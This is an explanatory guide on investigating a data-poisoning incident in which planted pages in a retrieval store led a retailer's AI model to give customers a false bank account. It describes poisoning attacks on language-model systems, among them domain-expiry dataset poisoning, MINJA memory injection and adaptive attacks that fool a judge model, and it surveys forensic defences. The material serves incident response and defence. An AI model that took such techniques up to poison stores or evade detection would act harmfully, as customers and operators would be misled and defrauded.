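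### A manifest entry

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a simple manifest for AI models that lists each file's path and hash. That is enough to detect a change, but an investigator also needs to know where the item came from and why somebody collected it. The following entry, for the seventh of the retailer's 12 chunks, has invented values, and its hashes are cut to eight characters.

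| Field | Sample value | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence identifier | INC-01-C07 | Gives the item one name in every later record |
| Chunk identifier | help-88213-3 | Matches the identifier in the answer log |
| Parent document | help-88213, document 2 of 3 | Leads to the other chunks from the same page |
| Position in the text | Characters 2,801 to 4,200 | Allows someone to cut the same passage out again |
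| File hash | 9c41e07a | Identifies the file as delivered |
| Extracted-text hash | 52b8d1f3 | Identifies what the software read |
| Chunk-text hash | e60a947c | Identifies what the model received |
| Metadata hash | 17fd3b82 | Identifies the labels attached at the time |
| Embedding hash | b3952ce6 | Identifies the stored numbers |
| Hashing rules | SHA-256; RFC 8785 for metadata; embedding as 768 four-byte numbers, lowest byte first | Allows anyone to repeat the calculation |
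| Source | Supplier feed, page "How refunds work" | Shows the route the text took |
| Ingestion time | 12 September 2026, 03:15 UTC | Marks the earliest answer it could have affected |
| Index version | Index 41, encoder 2.3 | Makes the similarity scores interpretable |
| Collector | On-call engineer, by name | Identifies who can testify to the collection |
| Collection time | 14 September 2026, 10:11 UTC; clock 2 seconds fast | Places the copy after the 10:02 block |
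| Tool | Export script 1.4, with the full command | Allows someone to check the method |
| Reason | Retrieved for a disputed answer; account number not the company's | Explains why this chunk is in the collection |
| Location | Quarantine store, folder INC-01 | Tells people where to find it |
| Status at collection | Withheld by the read-time filter; original still in the index | Shows what the responders had done so far |

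The reason field should describe what the engineer saw. "Malicious" is a conclusion, and it could prove wrong if the number turns out to belong to a subsidiary.

The status field is more awkward, because the chunk's status will change. If someone overwrites the entry each time, its hash changes as well, and the original version is lost. It is better to leave the entry as written and add later events to a custody log, such as this one for chunk 7:

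| Time (UTC) | Person | Event | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11 | On-call engineer | Exported the chunk from the index | Recorded five hashes |
| 10:25 | Security analyst | Placed it in the quarantine store | All five match |
| 14:40 | Security analyst | Gave a working copy to the investigator | All five match |

Together, the manifest and this log form the chain of custody. If the hashes matched at 10:25 but not at 14:40, investigators could use the log to narrow the change to that period and to the people who had access then. Writing the procedure during an incident is difficult, so In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) lists chain-of-custody instructions for affected systems and data among the items for an incident plan.

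Some systems can't fill in every field. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared software for agent memory and found that each product used its own record format. Cognee gave records internal identifiers that its public interface for adding data did not reveal. Munirathinam proposes a shared format with an optional source field, and reports that knowing where a memory came from helped most in recovering a poisoned store. He tested his own format on his own benchmark, so independent confirmation would be useful.

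### Proving that one chunk was in the snapshot

The retailer may have to show a bank that chunk 7 was in the assistant's store on the morning of the incident. It could hand over the hashes of all 200,000 chunks in the snapshot, which come to 6.4 megabytes at 32 bytes each, but a Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof.

Start with a store of only four chunks, A, B, C and D:

1. Hash each chunk to get four hashes.
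2. Join the hashes of A and B and hash the result. Do the same with C and D. Two hashes remain.
3. Join those two and hash the result. The last hash, called the root, depends on every chunk.

To prove that C was in the store, the retailer gives the bank C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The bank hashes C, combines that hash with D's and hashes the pair, then combines the result with the joint hash of A and B and hashes again. If the final hash matches the root that the retailer recorded on the day, C was in the store. To pass off a different chunk, someone would have to find another input that gives the same hash, which nobody knows how to do.

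Each round halves the number of hashes, so reducing 200,000 chunks to a single hash takes 18 rounds, since 200,000 is between 2¹⁷ (131,072) and 2¹⁸ (262,144). The proof needs one neighbouring hash per round, so it contains at most 18 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes, plus a note of which side each hash goes on. Proofs for all 12 poisoned chunks would take up less than 7 kilobytes.

When a round has an odd number of hashes, one is left without a partner. Here this first happens at 3,125 hashes. The manifest must state how to handle the leftover hash, because programs that handle it differently would compute different roots. It should also require one marker in front of each chunk and a different marker in front of each joined pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can present a joined pair as a chunk.

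The bank sees none of the other 199,999 chunks, which may include confidential material. However, a hash does not always hide what it was computed from. If a neighbouring chunk contained only an eight-digit number, the bank could hash all 100 million possibilities and find the one that matches. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to each chunk before hashing, but it needs to keep those values with the evidence so that the hashes can be checked later.

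### Protecting the evidence from an insider

Suppose the person who let the poisoned documents in works for the retailer and can write to the quarantine store. They change the account number in chunk 7, recompute the hash, put it into the manifest and rebuild the Merkle tree, and every check passes. A hash kept beside the data can detect accidental changes and tampering by intruders who can reach the data but not the manifest, but it can't detect tampering by someone who can rewrite both.

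A digital signature makes it harder for an insider to alter the manifest undetected. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the manifest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing tool, hashes the content and signs the short result, so the signing step doesn't have to process the whole file. The insider can still alter the manifest but can't sign the new version without the key. A signature offers no protection if the insider is the signer or otherwise holds the key. The key holder can also backdate a signature.

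A trusted timestamp guards against false dates. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the retailer sends only a hash, not the evidence itself, to an outside timestamping service. The service adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. If the retailer has the root timestamped at 10:50, just after the snapshot finishes, an insider who changes chunk 7 in November can get only a November timestamp for the new root. A timestamp proves that the data existed by a certain time, but the data could be much older.

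The insider could still throw away the September timestamp and claim that the November version is the only one. An append-only log protects against this because people can add entries but can't remove them. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes the one in Sigstore. One component, Fulcio, checks the signer's identity and issues a single-use certificate, and a log called Rekor records the certificate and the signing event. Separate monitoring tools check the entries. Such logs usually keep their entries in a Merkle tree, so anyone who has saved an earlier root can check that the log still contains every entry it had then.

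That protection works only if someone outside the insider's reach has saved the earlier root. If the retailer runs the log on its own servers and nobody else has a copy of the root, an administrator can rebuild the whole log. A public log solves this problem, but an entry may reveal who signed something and when, and so give away that the company has an incident. The retailer could instead use a private log and email the root to its outside lawyers every day. The root is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the documents.

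None of these measures helps if the insider altered the chunk before 10:11, when the engineer first hashed it. They also can't restore deleted evidence. If the insider deletes chunk 7, the log will show that it existed, but the engineer will need another copy to recover its contents.

### Hashes as block lists

The retailer can also use the hashes to look for the same text elsewhere, or to stop the feed from delivering it again. An exact hash almost never flags the wrong text, but an attacker can evade it just by adding a full stop to the page, which changes the hash completely. Converting text to lower case and removing extra spaces before hashing catches some altered copies, but not those with a changed word.

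Near-duplicate matching compares overlapping pieces of text, such as runs of five consecutive words. A 200-word chunk contains 196 such runs. If the attacker changes one word in the middle, five runs change and 191 stay the same. The two versions have 201 distinct runs between them, so the overlap is 191 ÷ 201, or about 95%. A filter that flags anything above 90% would catch the altered copy, but it would miss a thorough paraphrase or a copy with every fifth word changed.

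A near-duplicate search could also flag the genuine page. An attacker might make the poisoned page by copying the retailer's real refund page and replacing the account number. If the number counts as one word, the two pages are about 95% similar, and a filter that deleted matches automatically would remove the correct instructions. A person should therefore review near-duplicate matches. In this case, searching for the false account number, with spaces and dashes removed, would be more precise.

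A perceptual hash changes little when somebody resizes or re-encodes a picture, so it matches altered copies that an exact hash would miss, but it can also match pictures that differ in important ways. Lists of known illegal images use both kinds of hash.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of the drawbacks of exact matching. It examines image datasets that consist only of captions and web addresses. Anyone training on one has to download the images, perhaps years after the publisher made the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the same addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million. They bought a few domains to count downloads, but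 did not poison anything.

They proposed that publishers include a SHA-256 hash of each image as it was when they listed it, so that the download software can reject any image that has changed. They tested this on Conceptual Captions 3M, using the original images they had from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online. They found no signs of an attack on this dataset, so most of the changes were probably harmless, such as a website resizing its pictures.

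A perceptual hash would have kept more of these images, but Carlini and colleagues rejected it as a defence because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the perceptual hash of the original. The strictness of an exact hash is an advantage for proving that evidence is unchanged. However, a company cleaning a training set may need the 62% of its images that fail an exact hash check, and would then have to inspect the mismatches or obtain an archived copy of the originals.

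Hashes also only protect people who check them. Two of the older datasets in the study, PubFig and FaceScrub, published hashes of their images, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. Some versions of another dataset, LAION-5B, came with hashes of the web address and caption, which would still have matched if an attacker had replaced the image. After the researchers contacted the publishers, the publishers of six datasets added image hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

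### Model and dataset signing today

Since 2023, software companies have agreed on a common way to sign AI files. In April 2025, Google said it hoped to extend model signing to datasets, and expected that signed records could eventually automate much of the work of responding to a compromise. In June, the Open Source Security Foundation published a standard format, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). An OMS signature is a separate file that lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The bundle can include datasets as well as model weights and settings. Signers can use their own keys, company certificates or Sigstore.

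The retailer could use this format for its evidence folder. The announcement lists custom fields as a future feature, so the engineer should not rely on them to record the collector's name or the reason. It would be simpler to save the manifest in the folder and sign the whole folder, so that the signature also covers the manifest.

NVIDIA says it signs each version of the models in its catalogue with OMS. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), users still have to arrange verification themselves when they download a model, although a tool can now check signatures before a model starts. Carlini and colleagues found a similar problem with dataset hashes.

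Publishers also tend to sign too few of the files in a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings files, which many projects leave unsigned because people edit them often. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack. If the retailer signs its chunks but not the system prompt, an insider could change the prompt afterwards and make the assistant's behaviour look like the supplier's fault.

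Even a complete signature covers only the files the signer had. Many people run compressed versions of a model, which someone else has usually made from the signed original. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the files exactly. In a trial on four of these repositories, they rebuilt 7 of 8 files after working out two missing settings, so the main obstacle was poor record-keeping. They also point out that whoever makes the compressed version can sign a backdoored file as easily as a clean one.

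Signing a model does not connect it to a particular answer. Sharif, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, writes that no production system signs each output to tie it to a model version and its training data. The draft proposes a chain of signed statements to do this, but it is not a standard. For now, the retailer has to make the connection in its own logs. If it runs the model itself, it should record the hash of the model file that was running. Otherwise, it should record the provider's version name, which is weaker evidence because outputs can change while the name stays the same. Suzuki found that one commercial model gave the same labels for 70 requests in every run on one day, then different labels for one or two of them the next day, under the same version name.

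## Finding every poisoned record

The retailer's responders know of only 5 of the 12 poisoned chunks. They can look for the rest by lineage, collecting everything that shares a source, account or arrival time with a known poisoned record. They can also use traceback, which starts from the bad answer and looks for whatever caused it. Lineage can catch a poisoned record before it does any harm, but only if it shares an origin with a known one. Traceback works whatever the origin, but it only finds records connected with bad answers that somebody has noticed.

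### Following the lineage

The responders use the metadata of the 5 chunks to trace them to 2 parent documents, each split into 4 chunks, so they now have 8. Both documents came through the supplier feed on 12 September. The engineers then list all 400 chunks the feed has delivered since 9 September, the last day staff checked the refund answers and found them correct. The list includes the third poisoned document, so it contains all 12 poisoned chunks and 388 clean ones.

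A poisoned page can sit in the store for weeks before a customer asks the question it targets, so the search has to go back that far. Responders should check when each record last changed as well as when it arrived, since an attacker may alter an old page instead of adding a new one. If the records came through user accounts, they should also look for other accounts with the same contact details or similar text, because one person can open several.

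The engineers should check the source labels against the access logs before relying on them. If an employee had uploaded the pages under the supplier's name, a search by source would lead the engineers to block the supplier's pages and miss the employee's other uploads.

Having found the source documents, the responders need to follow the lineage forwards to every copy the system has made.

| Derived copy | How to find it | What people easily overlook |
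|---|---|---|
| Chunks | Search by parent document | Chunks from an earlier split of the same document, under old identifiers |
| Embeddings | Search by chunk identifier | A second index, such as one that engineers built to try out a new encoder |
| Answer caches | Search for the false account number, and for answers that used a listed chunk | Cached answers to reworded questions |
| Replicas (live copies of a database that share its load or replace it if it fails) | Check the list of database servers | A replica that was offline when the block went on |
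| Backups | List every backup since the documents arrived | A restore months later, which would bring the chunks back |
| Exports | Check download logs and scheduled jobs | Spreadsheets, test sets and copies on analysts' laptops |

Finding the false details in agents' summaries or trained models takes other methods, but at this stage the responders only need to list the copies. Editing a backup to remove 12 chunks would alter evidence, so it is better to label the backup and record which chunks to withhold if anyone restores it.

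This depends on links the software saved when it processed the documents. If the retailer's chunks had no parent identifier, an engineer could split the original files again with the same software version and compare hashes. But that wouldn't find passages someone had edited in the database.

### Tracing an answer to its causes

Work on tracing poisoned data began with training sets. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from an input that a poisoned neural network misclassified and works back to the training examples responsible. It groups the examples by their effect on the model's parameters. It then uses a quick form of unlearning, which adjusts a model as if it had not trained on certain data, to find groups that played no part in the error. It discards those groups and repeats until only the responsible examples remain. In tests with six types of attack on image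 and malware classifiers, over 98% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found almost 97% of the poisoned examples.

They worked with groups because a single poisoned example usually has little effect by itself. A standard method that estimates each example's influence separately scored below 69% on both measures in one of their tests. On a larger dataset, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, have since extended traceback to identify malicious participants in systems where many participants train a shared model on their own data.

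These methods don't suit the retailer, because its 12 chunks never changed the model's parameters. It may also be renting a model whose parameters it can't see. Zhang and colleagues designed RAGForensics for this situation. It needs the question, the wrong answer, access to the document store and a language model to act as judge:

1. Retrieve the K chunks that best match the question, where K is the number the system normally retrieves.
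2. Show the judge each chunk with the question and the wrong answer, and ask whether the chunk pushes towards that answer.
3. Exclude every chunk that the judge flags, and retrieve K chunks again from those that remain.
4. Stop when the judge has cleared K chunks. A search for this question now returns only cleared chunks.

The prompt tells the judge to ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is true. This helps the retailer, because a general-purpose model has no record of the company's real bank details. But it also means the judge will flag a legitimate page with an out-of-date account number. The assistant should stop using that page too, but the flag doesn't prove there was an attack.

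With K = 5, a run on the first complaint might go like this:

| Round | Chunks retrieved | Newly flagged | Cleared so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 poisoned | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 poisoned, 2 genuine | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 poisoned, 4 genuine | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 genuine | 0 | 5 |

The judge has examined 14 different chunks and flagged 9. The other 3 poisoned chunks rank below the fifth genuine one, so they can't affect the answer to this question, but they may come first when a customer words it differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the procedure on a set of reported questions and combine the results. The retailer can add to its set by searching the answer log for every answer that used one of the 9 chunks.

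The published algorithm removes flagged chunks from the database as it runs so that the search can return lower-ranked ones. On the live store, this would destroy evidence, including any innocent chunks that the judge flagged by mistake. An exclusion list, which tells the search to skip certain identifiers, has the same effect on the results without changing the store. The engineers should run the search on the snapshot, with the encoder version from the time of the incident. The live system's read-time filter is already withholding some chunks, so a search there would no longer return what the customer's question returned. The engineers should also save the short explanation that the judge is already prompted to give for each chunk.

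### How well the judge performs

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three question-answering datasets with three attacks. For each of the nine combinations, they collected 50 questions to which the poisoned system had given the attacker's answer. Each question had 5 poisoned texts, and K was 5. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly in every combination. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. Two other OpenAI models did about as well overall, but in their worst combinations one wrongly flagged 5.0% of harmless texts and one missed 7.6% of poisoned ones.

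The researchers also tried a simpler method, which was to ask the model that had given the wrong answer which texts it had relied on. This worked just as well against one of the attacks, catching nearly all the poisoned texts that contained instructions to the model, but it missed between 17% and 33% of those that stated false facts. The retailer's false refund pages state false facts, so the retailer would need the separate judge.

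After excluding the flagged texts, the researchers asked the questions again. The attacker's answer disappeared on two datasets and remained for 6% to 12% of questions on the third. But the system answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly, depending on the combination. It may have been unable to answer some of the others even before the attack. Removing the poisoned texts does not supply missing information, so the retailer should check that its genuine refund page is still in the data store.

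Asking again can also show whether the store was to blame. If the same wrong answer comes back after the exclusions, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it came from the model's training. But the judge might have missed a poisoned record, so this conclusion is safer if nobody can find the answer anywhere in the retrieved text. In the retailer's case, the store is almost certainly to blame, since a model is very unlikely to have learned one specific false account number in training.

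RAGForensics was also tested against two attacks that assume the attacker knows how it works. In one, each poisoned text ends with a sentence claiming that the text will lead to the correct answer. In the other, the poisoned text includes the correct answer alongside the false one so that it looks harmless. The judge still classified at least 96.4% of texts correctly, with at most 4.3% false positives and 4.7% misses.

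But a method's designers may not think of the attacks most likely to defeat it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the RAGForensics paper, reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the poisoned text and the wrong answer. The newer paper's method, RAGOrigin, takes chunks in batches of K, in order of similarity to the question. Instead of relying on a judge's reading of each text, it tests whether each batch alone makes the model repeat the wrong answer. It stops once half the batches tested so far have failed to do so. In the retailer's case, the chunks ranked 1 to 5 and 6 to 10 would probably make the model repeat the false details, and those ranked 11 to 15 and 16 to 20 probably would not. The search would then stop with 20 candidates, 6 more than RAGForensics examined.

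RAGOrigin then scores each candidate on three measures: how similar the chunk's embedding is to the question's, how much the chunk helps a second model predict the question, and how much it helps that model predict the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. A clustering program then splits the candidates into two groups by average score and flags the higher-scoring group. It makes two groups even when nothing is poisoned, so responders need separate reason to think the store caused the error. The researchers tested RAGOrigin with 15 attacks on seven datasets and report that it outperformed existing methods, including RAGForensics.

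RAGForensics can't trace untargeted attacks, in which the poisoned texts cause random wrong answers. If the assistant gave every customer a different false account number, the judge would have no consistent answer to compare the chunks with, so the retailer would have to rely more on lineage.

### Why many flagged chunks may be innocent

In the RAGForensics tests, about half the texts given to the judge were poisoned. Given 5 poisoned and 5 harmless texts, a judge with the worst error rates from the main tests would flag an average of 4.84 poisoned texts and 0.135 harmless ones, so about 97% of its flags would be correct.

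The retailer might want to run the same judge on all 400 chunks from the supplier feed, to narrow them down. Only 12 of those are poisoned, so the result is very different:

- Poisoned chunks flagged: 12 × 0.968 = 11.6
- Innocent chunks flagged: 388 × 0.027 = 10.5

The judge would flag about 22 chunks, and nearly half of them would be clean. Its error rates haven't changed, but there are now 32 clean chunks for every poisoned one. Running it on the whole store of 200,000 chunks would flag about 5,400 clean ones, so it makes sense to narrow the candidates by lineage or search ranking first.

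These figures extrapolate from tests on a different mix of texts. Zhang and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on texts that the search had ranked close to the question. Most of the feed's 400 chunks are about other subjects, so the judge would probably flag fewer of them by mistake. But real company pages are far more repetitive than the test datasets, and a judge may not be able to distinguish a genuine refund page from a poisoned copy with one number changed.

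If the retailer deleted everything the judge flagged, it would lose about 10 good chunks along with the 12 poisoned ones. If it quarantines all the flagged chunks instead, the good ones are only unavailable until someone has read all 22, which would take 66 minutes at 3 minutes each. The reviewer can compare the account numbers with the company's own records, which the judge couldn't do. Shan and colleagues add that false positives in this kind of work can lead to false accusations. The retailer should have more evidence than a language model's flag before telling the supplier that one of its pages is fraudulent.

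The judge could also miss some poisoned chunks. It would miss only 0.4 of the 12 on average, but if misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.968¹² = 0.32. So the retailer shouldn't release the other 378 chunks just because the judge cleared them. After a quick check, it can release the pages unrelated to refunds or payments and keep the rest blocked until a person has read them.

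### Finding the words responsible

A judge that flags a whole chunk doesn't show which part of it caused the wrong answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a method that tries to find the exact characters responsible. During normal operation, the system logs the text the model received for each answer and each chunk's position in that text. After a wrong answer, software hides part of the logged text, sends the rest to the model again and checks whether the wrong answer goes away.

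The software starts with the test that takes the least work, hiding the wrong answer in the highest-ranked chunk that contains it. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the software hides up to 5 chunks, one at a time, to find the most influential. It does the same with up to 5 sentences in that chunk and then up to 12 shorter phrases. Finally, it keeps shortening the most influential phrase to find the shortest piece that affects the answer.

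Cui and Liu tested this on two datasets with five attacks and six language models. They scored it by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when the method misses planted characters or marks characters that nobody planted. The averages for the five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one dataset and from 0.69 to 0.96 on the other, which has noisier search results. They also made what they describe as best-effort adaptations of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which weren't built to mark passages within chunks. These versions scored between 0.28 and 0.82.

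The scores cover only answers that matched a planted false answer in one of the retrieved chunks. For five of the models, between 25% and 48% of answers on the noisier dataset matched no planted answer, so the method had nothing to trace. Cui and Liu also acknowledge that the method may work better on attacks where the poisoned text states the false answer outright. The poisoned text in the retailer's case states the false account number outright, so RAGCharacter should do well on it.

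RAGCharacter examines only the chunks that reached the model, so it would not find the retailer's other 7 by itself. But it would give the responders the false account number, which they could search for in all 200,000 chunks, the answer cache, the exports and the logs. This search would find every copy that contains the number, whatever its source label. It would miss chunks with a different false number and passages that mislead customers without giving a number.

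The retailer should quarantine the whole chunk unaltered, rather than cut out the false number and put the rest back into service, and note the number's position in the custody log. The rest of the page also came from whoever planted the number, and Cui and Liu did not test whether removing the marked text still works after the system has indexed the documents again. If the page contains something useful, staff can write a new one.

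### When several records support the same answer

Hiding or removing records one at a time can fail when several of them support the same wrong answer. Suppose the harm score h is 1 if the assistant gives the false bank details and 0 if it doesn't. A record's influence is h with the record in place minus h without it. All 5 chunks behind the retailer's first complaint contain the false details. If an engineer removes any one of them, the model still receives the other 4 and gives the same answer, so each chunk has an influence of 1 − 1 = 0 and appears harmless.

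RAGCharacter partly avoids this problem by hiding the pieces it has already found while it looks for the next one. But it stops after three rounds by default, when 2 of the 5 chunks could still be producing the false answer. RAGForensics avoids the problem because its judge evaluates each chunk separately.

The best measurements of the effect come from agent memory. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calculates this influence score for every memory the agent retrieved before a harmful action. It also scores how far each memory contradicts others on similar subjects. This second score doesn't depend on a particular incident, so it can pick out a poisoned memory that the influence score misses. *MemAudit* then ranks all the memories by a weighted average of the two scores and removes those at the top.

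They tested MemAudit against MINJA, an attack in which a user plants false memories through ordinary conversation. In a question-answering task, the planted memories made the agent choose wrong options whenever a question contained the word "food". In a simulated online shop, they made an agent looking for toothbrushes buy a particular product. With three language models, the attack succeeded in 50% to 70% of cases in the first task and 80% to 83% in the second. The success rates after the audit depended heavily on how much of the memory was poisoned:

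| Task | Share of memory poisoned | Attack success after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 20% | 0% |
| Question answering | 25% | 40% to 70% |
| Question answering | 50% | 90% to 100% |
| Shopping | 15% | 0% |
| Shopping | 24% | 80% to 87% |
| Shopping | 63% | 97% to 100% |

For one model at 20%, the paper gives 0% in one place and 10% in another. Either way, the audit has almost no effect once about a quarter of the memory is poisoned. Tan and colleagues explain that poisoned memories then support one another, so removing one changes little. The poisoned memories also agree with each other, so they stand out less as contradictions.

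Even the good results depend on a setting that responders would find hard to choose. The perfect scores come from giving the influence score a weight of 0.6. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8, the attack still succeeded in 19% to 43% of cases. The researchers identified the best of these weights by measuring the attack's success under each one. In a real incident, responders have only a few known failures to check against, and the best weight for their system may be different.

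Responders also won't know at the start what share of the memory is poisoned, but lineage can give a rough upper limit. If an agent has 40 memories and 12 of them date from sessions with a suspicious user, up to 30% could be poisoned, which is beyond the range where MemAudit worked. In that case, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the memory or cleaning all of it. If only 3 of the 40 are suspect, the audit has a better chance of working. MemAudit leaves the memory unchanged until it has ranked every entry, so responders can run it on a copy and quarantine the top-ranked entries, which Tan and colleagues would delete.

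### Deciding when to stop

The retailer can use its answer log to check whether the list of poisoned records is complete. The documents arrived at 03:15 on 12 September, and the block went on at 10:02 on 14 September, almost 55 hours later. At 24 wrong answers an hour, the log should contain about 1,300. An engineer searches the log for the false account number and separately for answers that used any of the 12 chunks, then compares the two lists.

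If an answer contains the number but none of the 12 chunks was used to generate it, the number must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the cache, an earlier message in the conversation or a poisoned chunk that nobody has found. If one of the chunks was used but the answer doesn't contain the number, the answer may be harmless, or it may contain a second false number that nobody has searched for. The responders run another traceback from each unexplained answer and another lineage search from each new source. They can stop when they have traced every wrong answer to a listed record and another round finds no new records or sources.

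A poisoned page could still remain in the store if no customer has asked about its subject yet. It would have caused no wrong answers, and if it came from another source at another time, neither route would find it. The responders can reduce this risk by checking all bank details in the store against the company's own records, without waiting for a complaint.

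## Removing records from a search index without destroying them

The retailer's responders now have a list of all 12 poisoned chunks, and a read-time filter keeps those chunks from the assistant. The chunks are still in the live index, so the false bank details would return to the assistant's answers if the filter were disabled. The engineers want to remove the chunks from the index, but in most vector databases a delete command doesn't remove the record.

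### How a graph-based index works

The retailer's software could compare each question's embedding with all 200,000 stored embeddings. This gives exact results but slows down as the store grows, so vector databases usually search approximately. The most common method is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each embedding to some of its near neighbours and searches by following the links. According to *Three Algorithms for Merging Hierarchical Navigable Small World Graphs* (2025), the databases that use it include Oracle, Milvus, Weaviate and PostgreSQL with its vector extension.

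HNSW arranges the embeddings in layers. The bottom layer contains all of them, and each layer above contains a smaller selection, so a link in an upper layer tends to cover more distance. A search goes like this:

1. Start from an entry point in the top layer.
2. Compare the question with the neighbours of the current embedding and move to the closest one. Repeat until no neighbour is closer to the question.
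3. Drop to the next layer and continue from the same embedding.
4. In the bottom layer, keep a list of the best candidates found so far, and return the nearest 5.

Each embedding is therefore both a possible answer and a stepping stone to other embeddings. Suppose the search can reach the retailer's genuine refund page only through a poisoned chunk, which is plausible because the two texts are so similar. If the database removes the chunk and its links, the genuine page stays in the store but searches no longer find it. The database could link the removed chunk's neighbours to one another, but that takes many comparisons, and *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) points out that the extra links slow later searches.

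Databases commonly avoid the problem with soft deletion, which marks an embedding as deleted and leaves it out of the results but keeps its links. *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) expresses this as R = S \ F, where S is the set of results from an ordinary search, F is the set of marked embeddings, and R is the set of results left after removing them. Marking takes by far the least computation of any deletion method because it changes only F. But if every result in S is marked, R is empty, even when the store has good answers slightly further from the query.

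They compared soft deletion on HNSW with two alternatives: cutting out the embedding with its links, and rebuilding the whole index from what remained. Soft deletion was the fastest but left the worst search performance, and rebuilding left the best. In one test, they repeatedly replaced 100,000 embeddings in an index of 500,000, with a target of finding the true nearest embedding among the ten results for at least 84% of queries. Soft deletion met that target for only one round before the index needed rebuilding. The retailer is deleting 0.006% of its index, compared with 20% in each of those rounds, so it can ignore the effect on search quality and choose a method based on what happens to the evidence.

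### What soft deletion leaves on disk

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii and colleagues examined ChromaDB, Weaviate and FAISS, a search library that developers build into their own software. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia extracts into each and picked 10% at random to delete. They report that deleted embeddings persisted in all three, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The clearest case is ChromaDB, whose folder stayed the same size after the deletion. The 500 embeddings that the researchers read back from its index file were practically identical to the originals. The FAISS index they used has no delete function, and a request to remove an embedding produces an error. They could therefore read back all 5,000 embeddings, including the 500 they had counted as deleted. An application built on this index has to hide deleted records itself.

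They couldn't read Weaviate's file format, so they inferred that the embeddings were still there because the database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. But growth shows only that Weaviate wrote something new. Disk size is also a poor guide to whether data has been erased. In *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a thread on Weaviate's forum, a user posted a log from January 2025 in which the database cleaned up 162,375 deletion markers in 45 seconds, and complained that disk usage never decreased.

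The researchers also tested how much text they could get back from a deleted embedding. They used Vec2Text, a program that guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding and keeps adjusting the guess to bring the two embeddings closer. The results varied with the kind of text:

| Text behind the deleted embeddings | What Vec2Text recovered |
|---|---|
| 500 Wikipedia extracts | A partial match, scoring 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1 for shared word sequences |
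| 98 biographies of living people | 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places |
| 1,000 invented patient records | 49.9% of surnames, but no dates of birth or medical record numbers |
| 100 real intensive-care records | Almost nothing, until the researchers trained the program on medical text |

The third row matters most to the retailer. An account number, like a medical record number, is an arbitrary string, so engineers probably couldn't reconstruct the false one from an embedding. If they saved the 12 embeddings but lost the chunk text, they would lose the false account number, which the bank needs.

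### Deleted embeddings in later searches

A marked embedding keeps its links, so searches still pass through it. Chakraborttii and colleagues measured this by deleting 50 of 1,000 embeddings in FAISS. A search took an average of 672.7 comparisons both before and after soft deletion, and 669.9 after true deletion. True deletion also made searches 4.3% faster. The researchers suggest that someone with access to the search interface could use such a difference in speed to tell whether a record has really been deleted.

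They also report that 95% of the sets of nearest neighbours differed between soft and true deletion, and conclude that a deleted record still influences what other users find. This is weak evidence about ordinary searches, because the researchers made their queries by adding slight noise to the 50 deleted embeddings, so every query landed almost exactly where a record was missing. If the software fetched a fixed number of results and then dropped the deleted one, the list would be shorter than after true deletion, and that alone would make the sets differ. A customer asking about delivery times, far from any of the 12 chunks, would probably see no difference. One of the paper's tables describes the figure as 95% of neighbours instead of 95% of sets, which would be a much larger effect.

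A marked chunk can't mislead the model in this way either, because the search software doesn't pass on its text. It may still affect which genuine pages the search finds.

### Destroying a key instead of a record

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose epoch key rotation as a remedy. Each user has a separate encryption key. When a user asks for deletion, the software encrypts their embeddings with that key, discards it, and creates a new key for whatever the user stores later. It also signs a record of the event for auditors. Processing 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds, and Vec2Text recovered nothing from them afterwards.

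That zero was almost certain in advance, because properly encrypted data looks like random noise. The tests the paper labels "hard delete" also encrypted the embeddings and discarded the key, so they don't show how thoroughly a database's own clean-up removes embeddings.

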